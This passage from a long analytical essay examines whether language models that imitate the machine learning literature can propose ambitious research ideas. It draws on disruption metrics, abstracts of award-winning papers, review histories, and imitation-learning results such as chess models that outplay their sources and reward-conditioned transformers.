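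These results do not show whether machine learning papers have become more or less disruptive since 2014, the period that matters most for language models. The index may also be a poor measure for this field. When a new method replaces an old one, authors often keep citing the old one for years because reviewers expect to see it in the table of results. Their papers then cite both the new method and its references, which makes the new method look consolidating. Conversely, thousands of authors may cite a convenient dataset or training procedure without citing the work it was based on. That would give it a high score even if it challenged none of the field's assumptions.

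### Scientists who use AI

If the literature is narrowing, AI may be one of the reasons. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained a language model to recognise from titles and abstracts which papers had used AI methods, and checked its labels against experts' labels. The model labelled 310,957 papers, 0.75% of the total, as using AI.

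Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not, and received 4.84 times as many citations. Those who started as junior researchers led their first project 1.37 years earlier. To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues used a model to represent each paper as a point in a space where papers with similar content lie close together. They then compared batches of AI papers with batches of other papers. The typical batch of AI papers covered an area 4.63% smaller, and the difference appeared in more than 70% of over 200 subfields.

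Hao and colleagues describe this as AI adoption shrinking the range of topics, but their figure compares papers that use AI with papers that don't, and the two groups may differ for other reasons. AI methods need plenty of data, so scientists may use them mainly on well-studied problems, where the data already exist. Those scientists would then work on a narrow range of topics even without AI. Papers that use neural networks also share vocabulary, which could place them closer together in the space even when they address different questions. Since AI papers are under 1% of the total, the result cannot mean that science as a whole now covers 4.63% fewer topics.

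The career results have a similar weakness, because productive scientists may be quicker to adopt new tools. Hao and colleagues compared scientists at similar early stages of their careers and still found an advantage for adopters. This makes the explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

Most of the papers used older methods such as support vector machines, which sort data into categories, and the analysis of recent language models is only preliminary. Scientists used these tools to analyse data on questions they had already chosen, so the study provides little evidence about the questions that language models propose. But it suggests another reason why AI might favour familiar topics, since a system that looks for feasible projects may choose problems with plenty of data, whatever literature it learned from.

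### What a language model would learn from this literature

The dispute matters less for the imitation argument than it seems to, because the index measures how people cite a paper, not what the researchers attempted. Kohn and Sham's paper would count as consolidating, and an ambitious paper that nobody cited would not affect the result. The index also relies on citations from a paper's first five years, and Wang and colleagues found in other sciences that novel work often looks weaker in its early years than it does later.

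Papers can become less disruptive on average while still leaving a model plenty of disruptive work to learn from. Suppose a hypothetical field publishes 10,000 papers a year, and 500 of them are highly disruptive. Decades later, it publishes 100,000 a year, and 500 of them are highly disruptive. The share has fallen from 5% to 0.5%, but a model still has 500 new examples a year, in addition to all the old ones.

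Whether the share or the number of highly disruptive papers matters more depends on how the model uses what it has learned. A model that reproduced the mix of papers in the later literature would propose a highly disruptive idea once in 200 attempts instead of once in 20. If prompting or further training could lead the model to favor such ideas, the share would matter less than whether it had seen enough examples. Several hundred a year are probably enough to learn what these papers look like, but perhaps not what made them succeed.

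We can also learn little about the mix of papers at any one time from a trend over decades. A model trained mostly on recent papers would learn from the same mix whether the share of disruptive papers had fallen from 50% to 20% or risen from 5% to 20%. Most machine learning papers are recent, and the 2023 study stops in 2010, two years before AlexNet won the ImageNet contest. Even if Park and colleagues are right about the whole of science since 1945, their result covers almost none of the deep learning papers a model would imitate.

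## How landmark machine learning papers were first presented

A paper's abstract is better evidence of what its authors attempted than its citation count is, because they wrote it before anyone knew how influential the work would be. The imitation argument assumes that papers that present a benchmark gain usually contain modest ideas, so a model that learns to write such papers will have modest ideas too. The abstracts of papers that reshaped the field are a test of this assumption.

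### Eleven award-winning papers

Someone could pick famous papers to support either side, so this section uses the winners of the Test of Time awards at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Each award usually goes to a paper that the conference published ten years earlier. The three most recent awards at each conference went to eleven papers, not counting runners-up. These awards are from 2024 to 2026 at ICML and ICLR, and from 2023 to 2025 at NeurIPS, which has not yet announced its 2026 award.

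Deciding what an abstract "leads with" takes judgment, so the table records only whether each paper claimed in its abstract to beat the best published result on some task.

| Paper and conference | What it introduced | Record claimed in the abstract |
|---|---|---|
| *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases*, NeurIPS 2013 | Faster training of word2vec, which turns words into lists of numbers | No |
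| *Generative Adversarial Nets*, NeurIPS 2014 | Two networks that learn by competing | No |
| *Sequence to Sequence Learning*, NeurIPS 2014 | One network to read a sentence and another to write its translation | No, but close to the best |
| *Faster R-CNN*, NeurIPS 2015 | Faster detection of objects in images | Yes, on the PASCAL VOC image sets |
| *DeCAF*, ICML 2014 | Reuse of an image classifier's internal features for other tasks | Yes, on several vision tasks |
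| *Batch Normalization*, ICML 2015 | Rescaling the signals inside a network so that it trains faster | Yes, on ImageNet |
| *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ICML 2016 | Many copies of an agent that learn in parallel | Yes, on Atari games |
| *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, ICLR 2014 | Efficient training of models that generate data from hidden variables | No |
| *Adam*, ICLR 2015 | A training algorithm that adapts its own step sizes | No |
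| *Unsupervised Representation Learning with DCGANs*, ICLR 2016 | A stable design for adversarial networks that generate images | No |
| *Continuous Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ICLR 2016 | Learning to control movements such as steering | No |

Four of the eleven award-winning papers (36%) claimed a record, or five (45%) counting *Sequence to Sequence Learning*, which came close to one. Oh found the phrase "state-of-the-art" in 21% to 30% of abstracts at these three conferences in 2021, 2023 and 2025. The comparison is rough, because Oh searched for a phrase and the award-winning papers are from 2013 to 2016.

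With only eleven papers, the difference could easily be due to chance. If a quarter of all landmark papers claimed a record, 29% of samples of eleven would include four or more that did. The sample is still evidence against the view that landmark papers rarely claim a record. If only 10% did, about 2% of such samples would include four or more.

The scores usually come late in these abstracts. *Faster R-CNN* begins with a bottleneck in existing detectors, which relied on a separate, slow program to suggest where objects might be. It replaces that program with a network that shares its computation with the detector, and only then reports 73.2% accuracy on one of the image sets, at five images a second. NeurIPS (2025) praised this combination of accuracy and speed when it announced the award, and put the paper's citations at more than 56,700.

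According to its abstract in AIhub's *Congratulations to the #ICML2024 award winners* (2024), *DeCAF* opens with the question of whether features learned for one set of tasks could serve others. None of the eleven abstracts opens with a score, though *Sequence to Sequence Learning* presents a translation score as its "main result". By a strict definition, then, at most one of the eleven papers led with a benchmark result. No comparable count exists for ordinary papers, so only the looser measure allows a comparison.

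### Benchmark records that changed the field

The rule excludes several of the most cited papers in machine learning because they appeared at another conference or in other years. They are worth examining because critics and defenders of benchmarks often bring up the same few, but they can't show how common record claims are.

Among landmark papers, AlexNet's comes closest to the stereotype of a machine learning paper. In the second sentence of their 2012 abstract, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton reported error rates on ImageNet "considerably better than the previous state-of-the-art". They ended the abstract with their result in that year's ImageNet contest, where the correct label was missing from the network's five best guesses for 15.3% of images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. A reader could reasonably have expected the paper to lead to better image classifiers, but not that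 most of the field would switch to deep learning.

In 2015, He, Zhang, Ren and Sun began their paper on residual networks by stating that deeper networks are harder to train. Adding layers to an ordinary network could make it worse even on its own training images. In principle this should not happen, because the extra layers could pass their input along unchanged. The researchers made that easy by having each block of layers learn a correction *F*(*x*), which the network adds to the block's input *x*, so a block can leave its input unchanged by learning a correction of zero. They trained networks of up to 152 layers, and a combination of several won the 2015 ImageNet contest with an error of 3.57%. Later researchers used the same method in many other kinds of network, including the transformer.

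"Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, is the clearest example of a large idea presented in the usual form. Its abstract looks much like that of any paper on a new translation system, although the idea dropped an assumption that most people in the area shared. The best translation systems then read a sentence one word at a time and also used attention, which lets a network weigh how relevant each word is to the one it is processing. Vaswani and colleagues removed the word-by-word reading and kept the attention, so a network could process all the words at once. They reported a score of 28.4 on an English-to-German test, more than 2 points above the previous best, using BLEU, which measures the overlap between a machine's translation and human ones.

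Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio introduced attention in a paper that was the runner-up for ICLR's 2025 Test of Time award. They claimed only to match existing translation systems, whereas "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the closely related Transformer, reported record translation scores.

Two groups presented the idea behind today's image generators in different ways. In 2015 Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues proposed gradually destroying the structure in data by adding noise, then training a model to reverse the process. They presented this as a solution to the general problem of building models that are flexible but still easy to calculate with, and they credited physics for the idea. In 2020 Ho, Jain and Abbeel used these diffusion models and opened their abstract with "high quality image synthesis results". They reported a state-of-the-art FID of 3.17 on a standard set of small images.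 FID measures how far generated images differ from real ones, so lower is better. Judging by presentation, the 2015 paper was ambitious and the 2020 paper was incremental. That is largely right by the definition of an incremental idea, but the 2020 paper did much more to convince researchers that the approach worked.

In 2008, Collobert and Weston trained a single neural network to do several language tasks at once, when researchers mostly used simpler models. By the time the paper won ICML's award, both men worked at Facebook, which says the paper's ideas took several years to become mainstream because they were so different from other work in language processing (Facebook, 2018). Even so, the abstract ended by claiming state-of-the-art performance.

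### Papers that led with a problem or a capability

*Generative Adversarial Nets* presented a new way to train a model. Its abstract gave no scores and described a game in which one network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones, so each improves by trying to beat the other. In the body of the paper, Goodfellow and colleagues compared their results with earlier methods but did not claim that their images were better. They asked readers to judge the method's potential.

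The 2020 paper on GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, is a more mixed case. Brown and colleagues started from the limitation that existing systems needed thousands of labelled examples for every new task, while people often need only a few. They showed that a model with 175 billion parameters could attempt many tasks after reading a few examples in its prompt. On dozens of existing benchmarks, they reported that GPT-3 sometimes came close to the best specialised systems, though it scored below them on many tests. They used the scores as evidence for the new capability.

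*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy et al.), the runner-up for ICLR's 2024 Test of Time award, reported that changes too small for a person to notice could make a network misclassify an image. No benchmark for this weakness existed at the time, and many researchers have worked on it since.

A paper can also look incremental without claiming a record. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, by Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, presented several improvements to a model they had recently introduced. *Continuous Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* adapted the ideas behind a successful method to a new kind of problem. If a language model proposed either idea today, a sceptic could cite it as evidence that AI ideas are modest.

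A Test of Time award recognises influence, and an idea can be influential without being ambitious. Kingma and Ba designed Adam to combine the advantages of two recent training algorithms, the kind of proposal that people complain about when it comes from a model. ICLR (2025) now calls Adam one of the most widely adopted training algorithms in deep learning. *Batch Normalization* likewise added a component to existing networks and reached the same accuracy in one fourteenth of the training steps, according to the abstract in AIhub's *Congratulations to the #ICML2025 award winners!* (2025).

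Some of the award winners therefore show that modest ideas can matter a great deal. The transformer and Collobert and Weston's network are better evidence that a modest presentation can hide an ambitious idea, but two cases don't show how often this happens.

### What reviewers turned down

The most popular rejection story is about word2vec, and people often tell it wrongly by treating two papers as one. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Chen and colleagues, 2013) was the paper at ICLR, and the 2023 NeurIPS award went to its follow-up, which NeurIPS accepted in 2013. The forum post *From "Strong Reject" to AI Revolution* says that a single paper received "strong reject" ratings from ICLR's reviewers and later won the award.

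The bibliography DBLP lists the ICLR paper as a workshop poster, a common outcome in the conference's first year. According to Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2013 Venue Overview*, the organisers accepted 23 of 67 submissions, sent 32 to the workshop and rejected 12. The paper therefore appears to have been moved to the workshop rather than rejected outright. The forum post quotes none of the reviews. The paper claimed state-of-the-art results, though on a test created for it.

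The reviews of the follow-up word2vec paper are public. One reviewer called its extensions "incremental" but still recommended acceptance. Another called the improvements "somewhat ad-hoc" and complained that the paper did not explain why its simplified training method beat the one it approximated. Both thought a comparison with earlier word vectors was unfair because word2vec had learned from as much as 30 times more text, so its advantage might have come from the data and not the method.

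Mikolov and colleagues replied that they wanted the best possible word vectors and had not tried to show that their model learned more from the same amount of text. Their method was so fast that it could learn from far more text. The reviewers were right that the comparison did not isolate the method's effect, but Mikolov's team had identified what made the method valuable, and a comparison on equal amounts of data would have hidden this advantage. Gundersen (2025), in *A History of Large Language Models*, sees a similar pattern across the field, in which simple methods that scale seem to beat clever methods that don't scale.

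The other usual example is knowledge distillation, which trains a small network to copy the outputs of a larger one or a group of them. Blockchain News' *AI Model Distillation* reports a December 2025 post in which Jeff Dean said that NeurIPS rejected *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) in 2014 because reviewers thought it unlikely to have significant impact. The preprint lists the 2014 NeurIPS deep learning workshop, which fits Dean's account but doesn't prove it. NeurIPS publishes no reviews of papers it rejected that year.

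Dean's version of the objection closely matches an option on the 2014 NeurIPS review form, "incremental and unlikely to have much impact", which the reviewers may have chosen without much thought. They had some grounds for calling the paper incremental, because "Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" credited earlier researchers with showing that one model could absorb the knowledge of many, and said it was developing their approach further. But the reviewers were wrong about its impact, and Cortes and Lawrence found that reviewers at that conference were also poor at predicting the impact of the papers they accepted.

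The reviewers of both word2vec and distillation seem to have doubted that an extension of earlier work was important enough. If anything, they underrated modest ideas that turned out to be very useful, so these cases don't show that reviewers reject ambitious papers in favour of benchmark gains.

### What a record claim reveals

Whether a record claim says anything about a paper's importance depends on how common such claims are among landmark papers and among the rest. Bayes' rule makes this precise:

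odds of a landmark after reading the claim = odds before × (share of landmarks with a claim ÷ share of other papers with a claim)

Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 10,000 papers are landmarks, and that 30% of landmarks and 30% of other papers claim a record. Then 30 landmarks and 2,970 other papers make the claim, so a paper that claims a record has a 1% chance of being a landmark, the same as a paper picked at random. When the two shares are equal, a record claim doesn't help identify landmarks.

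If 36% of landmark papers claimed a record, as among the award winners, and 25% of other papers did, a record claim would raise the chance that a paper is a landmark to about 1.4%. If only 10% of landmarks claimed one, the chance would fall to about 0.4%. In both cases, the vast majority of papers are not landmarks, whether or not they claim a record.

The same formula would work for ambitious papers instead of landmarks, and the imitation argument depends on that version, but nobody knows the shares it requires. The transformer abstract shows that some ambitious papers claim record results, but a list of famous examples cannot establish much more than that.

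### Hindsight and survivorship

Organisers choose Test of Time Award winners after seeing how influential the papers became. For the 2020 award, according to Analytics India Magazine, NeurIPS listed the 12 most cited papers from its 2009 to 2011 conferences and asked 64 senior area chairs to vote. The winner was Hogwild!, a method that lets many processors train a model at once without waiting for one another. A sample of winners shows what successful papers looked like, but not how many equally ambitious papers failed.

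Selection could also distort the share of papers that claim a record. Researchers are more likely to try a method that sets a record, so a record may help make a paper a landmark, as it probably did for AlexNet. Record claims would then be more common among landmarks than among equally good ideas that nobody adopted. Some large ideas without impressive scores may also have gone unpublished or unnoticed, in which case ambitious work without a record is more common than it is among the award winners.

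The rejection stories have the same weakness. People retell them because the papers became famous, and ignore the much more common cases in which a rejected paper was as unimportant as the reviewers thought. A headline such as *Rejection ≠ Failure*, about a paper that NeurIPS rejected and another conference later honoured, doesn't show how often this happens.

Prize committees that judge new papers lack hindsight. When ICLR (2026) announced its outstanding papers, it acknowledged that its selection could miss excellent work and that experts may find some of the best research controversial. It said it looked forward to 2036, when the community will see which of the year's papers have lasted.

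### Judging proposals and learning from papers

A language model's proposal can look like a typical benchmark paper and still contain a large idea. Suppose that in early 2017 a model had proposed a translation system that used only attention, with English-to-German translation as the main test. A judge might well have classed it as a small change to translation systems. To grade it fairly, the judge would have had to ask which assumption the proposal dropped and what else might change if it worked. This doesn't justify grading every modest-looking proposal generously, because most papers of this form are modest and there is no reason to expect better of a model.

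The form of an abstract also gives a model little help in learning which papers matter. In 2013 NeurIPS accepted a rival to word2vec, *Learning word embeddings efficiently with noise-contrastive estimation*, by Mnih and Kavukcuoglu. They too sped up the training of word vectors, and one reviewer noted that the general idea was not new. In the abstract they claimed results comparable to the best reported, using a quarter of the data and less than a tenth of the computing time. No claim in the word2vec abstract is that specific, so a model that read only the two abstracts would have little basis for predicting that the word2vec paper would win the award.

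The difference is obvious in later text, because thousands of papers cite word2vec and the transformer, and surveys and histories treat them as turning points. A model can therefore learn which papers became landmarks, and it may learn to associate research ideas with their later importance. But surveys and histories can simplify the past. Strohmaier writes in *10 Years of word2vec* that later applications overshadowed the original motivations for the work, and Gundersen warns that any summary of the field's history loses detail.

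A model that learns mainly from retrospectives may therefore learn a simplified history, in which the transformer was the start of large language models from the outset, and overlook that it was introduced for translation. That history would help the model explain past successes, but to recognise a new one it must judge an idea before anyone has written about its consequences. Researchers can test this ability by training a model to predict later citations from an abstract alone, provided that they keep text written after the paper out of its training data.

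## Theory: when imitation can exceed its source

Some programs that only imitate people outperform everyone they learned from, although most people, including many researchers who design such systems, would expect an imitator to do about as well as the people it copies. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey of systems that learn from demonstrations, says that their purpose is generally to replicate an expert's behaviour, not to outperform the expert. The programs that do better than their sources manage it mainly by removing mistakes that different people make in different ways. The same process can also remove ambition, so a language model may know which papers became landmarks and still propose nothing like them.

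### What a perfect predictor would propose

Let *p* be the true frequency of each possible continuation of a text and *q* the probability that a network assigns to it. The average penalty in pretraining, known as the cross-entropy, splits into two parts:

−Σ *p* ln *q* = −Σ *p* ln *p* + Σ *p* ln(*p*/*q*)

The part without *q* is the entropy of the text, which the network cannot change. The other part is the added penalty for having the wrong probabilities, and it is never negative. Because ln *x* is at most *x* − 1 for any positive *x*, the sum Σ *p* ln(*q*/*p*) is at most Σ (*q* − *p*), which is 0 since *p* and *q* each sum to 1. Inverting the fraction changes the sign of its logarithm, so Σ *p* ln(*p*/*q*) is at least 0, and it equals 0 only when *q* matches *p*. In the earlier example, the penalty of 0.90 was all entropy, and the network that put 90% on the most common continuation had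 a penalty 0.31 higher because it was overconfident.

A perfect predictor would match the distribution it learned from, including its ambitious proposals. Real networks only approximate that distribution, and they probably do worst on rare kinds of text, where they have the fewest examples.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Transcendence* that a network that exactly matches the distribution of its training data can never outperform the best of the experts it learned from, if each expert contributed equally to every kind of situation. Suppose three chess players find the best move 70%, 50% and 30% of the time. A program that copies them in equal shares finds it 50% of the time, their average. To do better, it has to depart from the distribution it learned.

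### Averaging out errors

Suppose that every player finds the best move half the time and otherwise makes one of two mistakes, each a quarter of the time. A program that copies the players faithfully is also right half the time. But a program that always plays their most common move is right every time, because each mistake is less common than the best move.

Temperature controls how far a program goes in this direction. By the usual definition, the program raises each probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, it squares the probabilities before rescaling, and the best move's probability rises from 50% to 67%. As the temperature approaches zero, that probability approaches 100%.

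Zhang and colleagues describe low temperature as a majority vote among the experts. The vote can be right even when most voters are wrong. Zhang and Malach (2024), in a blog post about the paper, describe two experts who both usually choose badly, but in different ways. With invented numbers, suppose each expert picks the right action 40% of the time and makes a mistake 60% of the time, always the same one, but a different one for each expert. On average the right action has a probability of 40% and each mistake 30%, so the right action is the most likely.

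Zhang and colleagues tested this in practice by training networks of about 50 million parameters on games from a pool of about a billion played on lichess.org, a free chess site. One network saw only games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500, which is about the average player's rating. The networks learned to predict the next character in written records of games, without being given the rules, a picture of the board or the players' ratings. The researchers then rated each network by having it play 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, at three of its weaker settings.

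At a temperature close to zero, the networks that had learned from chess players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500, higher than any player in their training data. The network that had learned from players rated up to 1500 did not exceed its sources. Lowering the temperature raised the 1000 network's estimated chance of winning from 37.8% to 40.0% on average, mostly because the network stopped blundering in a small number of positions.

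The researchers think the 1500 network failed to improve because its data were less diverse. To check, they used normalized entropy, a measure from 0 to 1 of how evenly the players' choices were spread over the legal moves. Entropy was highest in the data from the weakest players and lowest in the data from players rated up to 1500. But they compared only three datasets, and only on positions common enough to appear many times, which are mostly openings and endgames. Better players also agree more because they make fewer mistakes, so the 1500 network may simply have had fewer errors to remove.

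Maia 1, an earlier chess program with a different kind of network, also plays better than the players it learned from. They were rated between 1100 and 1200, and it consistently plays at around 1500. Zhang and Malach say it inspired their study. Voting does not replace better examples, though. *CHSM8* (2026) tested a newer chess network, which also learned only by prediction, against the one that Zhang and colleagues had trained on players rated up to 1500. The newer network won 163 games, drew 30 and lost 7. The *CHSM8* researchers had expected a large gap because of the older network's weak training data, but the two networks may also differ in design.

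### Expertise that no single person has

An imitator can exceed its sources by means other than voting. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) dropped the assumption that every expert writes equally about everything. They invented a world of fictional people, places and relations, gave simulated experts partial and often false knowledge of it, and trained small language models on what the experts wrote.

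An experiment supported the voting result. A model that imitated 100 experts, each of whom knew only 20% of the facts, answered more than 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of zero, but did little better than a single expert at a temperature of 1. However, the researchers made the experts' errors random and independent, and they note that real people often share misconceptions, so the majority can be wrong.

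A model can also overcome shared misconceptions if people write mostly about what they know. For example, lawyers write most of the text about water law, so a model answering a question about it draws mostly on their text. With enough simulated experts, each writing more often about facts they had right, the model came close to perfect accuracy even though each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts.

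Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, makes the same argument but warns that if the people who write most about a subject know least about it, as may happen with conspiracy theories, a model that imitates them will do worse than the average person. Research ideas may be a case like this. People with good judgment probably write most of the essays on choosing research problems, which should help a model give general advice. But everyone who publishes writes down research ideas, and people who produce many small papers write down more of them than people who spend three years on one large question.

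In their hardest test, Abreu and colleagues asked the model questions that no single simulated expert could answer, because each required joining two facts known to different experts. Guessing from simple patterns gave 20% accuracy. The model reached 34% after practising on joined facts from within single areas of expertise, 37% when the training text phrased the facts in varied ways, and over 60% when it could write out the intermediate step. This test is the closest the experiments come to a new research idea, since many ideas join results from separate literatures. But every answer followed from facts already in the text, and Abreu and colleagues say their framework does not cover the discovery of new skills. Cunningham thinks such combinations are possible, but in 2023 he had not found a clear question that a language model could answer and no human could. The models he was writing about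 were much weaker than those of late 2026.

### Scattered errors and shared habits

The arithmetic that removes blunders in chess also makes ambitious ideas rarer if most ideas are modest. The table applies the same rule to the chess example, where the best move has a 50% share, and to the earlier invented literature, where 10% of ideas are ambitious.

| Temperature | Share of best moves | Share of ambitious ideas |
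|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41% | 19% |
| 1 | 50% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 2.2% |
| 0.25 | 89% | 0.07% |

Sampling at low temperature favours the most common output. In chess that is the best move, but in machine learning papers it is the incremental idea. Low-temperature imitation therefore removes errors that vary from source to source and strengthens the habits that sources share.

The modesty of typical research ideas looks much more like a shared habit than a scattered error. Researchers face similar reviewers and hiring committees and use the same popular datasets, and where these favour safe projects, they push everyone in the same direction. Mistakes in execution, such as a missing comparison or a badly chosen statistical test, are more scattered, because most researchers avoid any particular one. A model could therefore learn to describe a typical project more soundly than the typical researcher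 does, but still propose equally modest projects.

The effect could appear even in a field where most ideas are ambitious, because ambitious ideas tend to differ from one another more than incremental ones do. Suppose 40% of proposals are of one modest kind, and the other 60% are ambitious but split evenly over twenty kinds, at 3% each. The modest kind is the most common, so it would win a vote among the proposals, and sampling at a temperature of 0.5 would raise its share from 40% to 90%.

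These calculations again treat a whole idea as one choice, so the real effect could be weaker or stronger. Raising the temperature is a poor remedy. A temperature of 2 nearly doubles the ambitious share in the table, but it also makes misplaced words and false claims more likely.

### Asking for better work

A model can also exceed the average of its training data if it is told what quality of work to imitate. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) tried this on games and simulated robots. Its network learned from records of past attempts, in which each action was preceded by the total reward that the attempt collected from that point on. When given a high total after training, the network would produce the actions that tended to be followed by high rewards.

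"Decision Transformer: Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling" illustrates how imitation can exceed its source with the task of reaching a goal on a graph in as few steps as possible. The training data were random walks, most of them wasteful. A network trained only to predict the next move in those walks would wander too. The paper's model also learns from the total reward remaining at each step, which is higher for shorter paths. When given the highest total it predicts is achievable, it finds the shortest path, although its training data included no expert demonstrations.

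Their experiments with simulated robots show when this helps. The scores below are averages of the individual results for three robots, on a scale where 100 is expert performance.

| What the network learned from | Plain imitation | Imitation with a requested reward |
|---|---|---|
| One mediocre controller | 61.4 | 61.4 |
| The whole learning history of a mediocre controller | 22.9 | 62.0 |
| Equal parts mediocre and expert controllers | 58.7 | 100.8 |

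Asking the network for a higher score helped only when the quality of the data varied. If the data included expert examples, the network then reached expert level. In many cases, imitating only the best tenth or quarter of the data worked about as well, which suggests that asking for a higher score mostly works by directing the network to the better examples. Occasionally the network did exceed its data. In the Atari game Seaquest, asking for more than the highest score in the dataset sometimes produced better play. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that asking for a score far above any in the data requires the network to extrapolate, and training does not determine what it will do then.

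The same approach works on ordinary text. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) used a classifier to score each sentence of the training text for offensiveness, then put a marker for good or bad in front of it. The model still learned from all the text. When its output began with the good marker, its average offensiveness score was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model trained on the same text without markers. The same classifier labeled the training text and scored the output, and the models were small, with 124 million parameters, but a thirteenfold drop is large.

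Using a marker to steer a model towards landmark papers would be harder than using one to steer it away from offensive sentences, which it seldom produced anyway. The model would have to produce something rare, which is closer to finding the shortest path in a set of random walks. There would also be few examples. If one paper in a hundred is a landmark, the roughly 66,000 papers that Oh counted at six conferences from 2021 to 2025 include about 660. Marking the best tenth would give ten times as many examples, but most of them would be good papers rather than landmarks.

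Several hundred examples might be enough if the model learned how research works from all the other papers and needed the marker only to know which direction to take. But unlike a good route on a game's map, which stays good however often someone uses it, an idea can be a landmark only once. A model that learned what past landmarks look like might propose dropping word-by-word reading from translation systems, years after the transformer did it. It would need to learn how landmarks relate to what the field believed just before them, and each landmark is only one example of that relation.

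The marker would also select for luck. According to the survey of reinforcement learning, when outcomes depend on chance, conditioning on a high reward favours actions with a small chance of a very high reward over actions that are better on average. Suppose researchers start equal numbers of safe and risky projects, and 1% of the safe ones and 5% of the risky ones become landmarks. Five out of six landmarks then come from risky projects, so a model asked for a landmark would mostly propose risky ones, even if the safe ones are worth more on average. Someone worried about timid ideas might welcome that, although 95% of the risky projects would not become landmarks.

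If the model has had no special training, a user can only make the request in words, such as by asking for a "groundbreaking" idea. The model then draws on text that uses such words. Some of that text describes real landmark work, but in much of it authors are praising their own papers, so the request may change the proposal's tone more than its substance.

### Drawing many ideas and choosing one

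A model that rarely produces an ambitious idea can still produce one if sampled often enough. If 10% of its ideas are ambitious and each draw is independent, the chance that at least one of twenty is ambitious is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. At a temperature of 0.5, the ambitious share falls to 2.2% and the chance for twenty draws falls to 36%, so it would take 96 draws to get back to 88%. Low temperature is therefore a bad setting for generating many ideas and choosing among them, even if it gives the best single answer to a question with one right answer.

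Someone then has to find the ambitious idea. Suppose a judge recognises 80% of ambitious ideas but mistakes 20% of the others for ambitious ones. If 10% of the ideas are ambitious, 31% of those the judge selects will be. If 2.2% are, only 8% of those selected will be, because the judge's mistakes far outnumber its correct selections. The judge raises the share of ambitious ideas about threefold or fourfold in both cases, but when they are rarer, it takes a much better judge to reach the same final share.

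The calculation shows that a critic can help a good deal by reordering a model's ideas, as long as the model sometimes produces ambitious ones and the critic judges better than chance. Bisht and colleagues argued that critics don't help because they can only reorder what a model has already produced. Their objection is stronger if the critic is another model trained on the same literature, since it may share the generator's bias toward familiar ideas. A vote among several such critics would not help much either, because voting does not remove errors they all share.

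People often recognise good work that they could not have produced, which gives some reason for optimism about selection. Cunningham treats this as tacit knowledge, which people use in their judgments but cannot explain. If a model learns to predict those judgments, searching for outputs that it scores highly can produce things the judges could not have made. He cites an experiment in which a model was trained on people's ratings of summaries, and people then preferred its summaries to human-written ones 70% of the time. He points out that the people who wrote the human summaries may not have been aiming at what the raters valued.

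Readers can judge a summary in a minute, but it may take years to learn whether a research idea is good. Training experiments are needed to find out how well models can learn to judge papers. If models learn only to recognise what reviewers like, searching for ideas they score highly would find more of what reviewers like.

### Whether prediction demands more than imitation

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting a text can take more intelligence than writing it. He thinks that treating the model as a cleverly sampled copy of its sources, as the discussion so far has done, underestimates what prediction requires. For example, the internet probably contains lists that give the product of two prime numbers and then the two primes. Anyone can write such a list by choosing the primes and multiplying them,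 but to predict it, a model would have to factor the product, which is extremely hard for large numbers.

His example of scientific papers is more relevant to research. Researchers learn their results by running an experiment, but a network that predicts a paper's results section from its methods section has to work out what the experiment will show. Understanding the subject better lowers its loss. So pretraining rewards a network for predicting results that the researchers may not have foreseen.

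Several LessWrong commenters objected to how far Yudkowsky took the argument in *GPTs are predictors not imitators*. One thought it was confused to say that predicting text is harder than being a human, because human brains also predict what they will see and hear, and that task has no upper limit either. Another saw no reason to believe that networks of realistic size could ever predict well enough for the argument to matter. Yudkowsky replied that he was answering a narrower claim, that training on human text cannot make a system smarter than the text. He seems to be right about that, but we can infer little about what a network learns from what its training rewards. For example, training on lists of large products and their factors rewards factoring, but no language model has learned to factor large numbers that way.

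The argument is also about what a model is able to do, whereas the complaint about AI ideas is at least partly about what it tends to propose. A network trained to predict a paper's results section must also predict its introduction, where the researchers say what they set out to do. There, the network is penalized least when it best predicts their choice, however dull. Yudkowsky compares the predictor to an actress who can play a person's mistakes without being equally prone to them. Similarly, a model could be able to tell that a project will probably lead nowhere and still propose it, because the kind of researcher it is imitating proposes such projects.

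Cunningham uses a hypothetical example to show how the wording of a request could matter. Suppose a model trained on astronomical records picked up a pattern in the planets' movements that no astronomer had noticed. If someone asks where Venus will be on a certain date, the model may answer as an astronomer would, and get it wrong. If someone gives it the beginning of a record that says where observers saw Venus on that date, the model may complete it correctly. Cunningham knew of no clear case of a language model that beat people in this way. But the example suggests that a user could look for research ideas by having a text predictor predict the results of many possible experiments and choosing those with surprising predicted results, instead of asking it for a good idea.

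### Whether discoveries lie outside the distribution

The opposing view is that a text predictor cannot make discoveries, because it can only produce more of what it has seen and discoveries are by definition something else. This view is hard to make precise because "outside the distribution" can mean several things.

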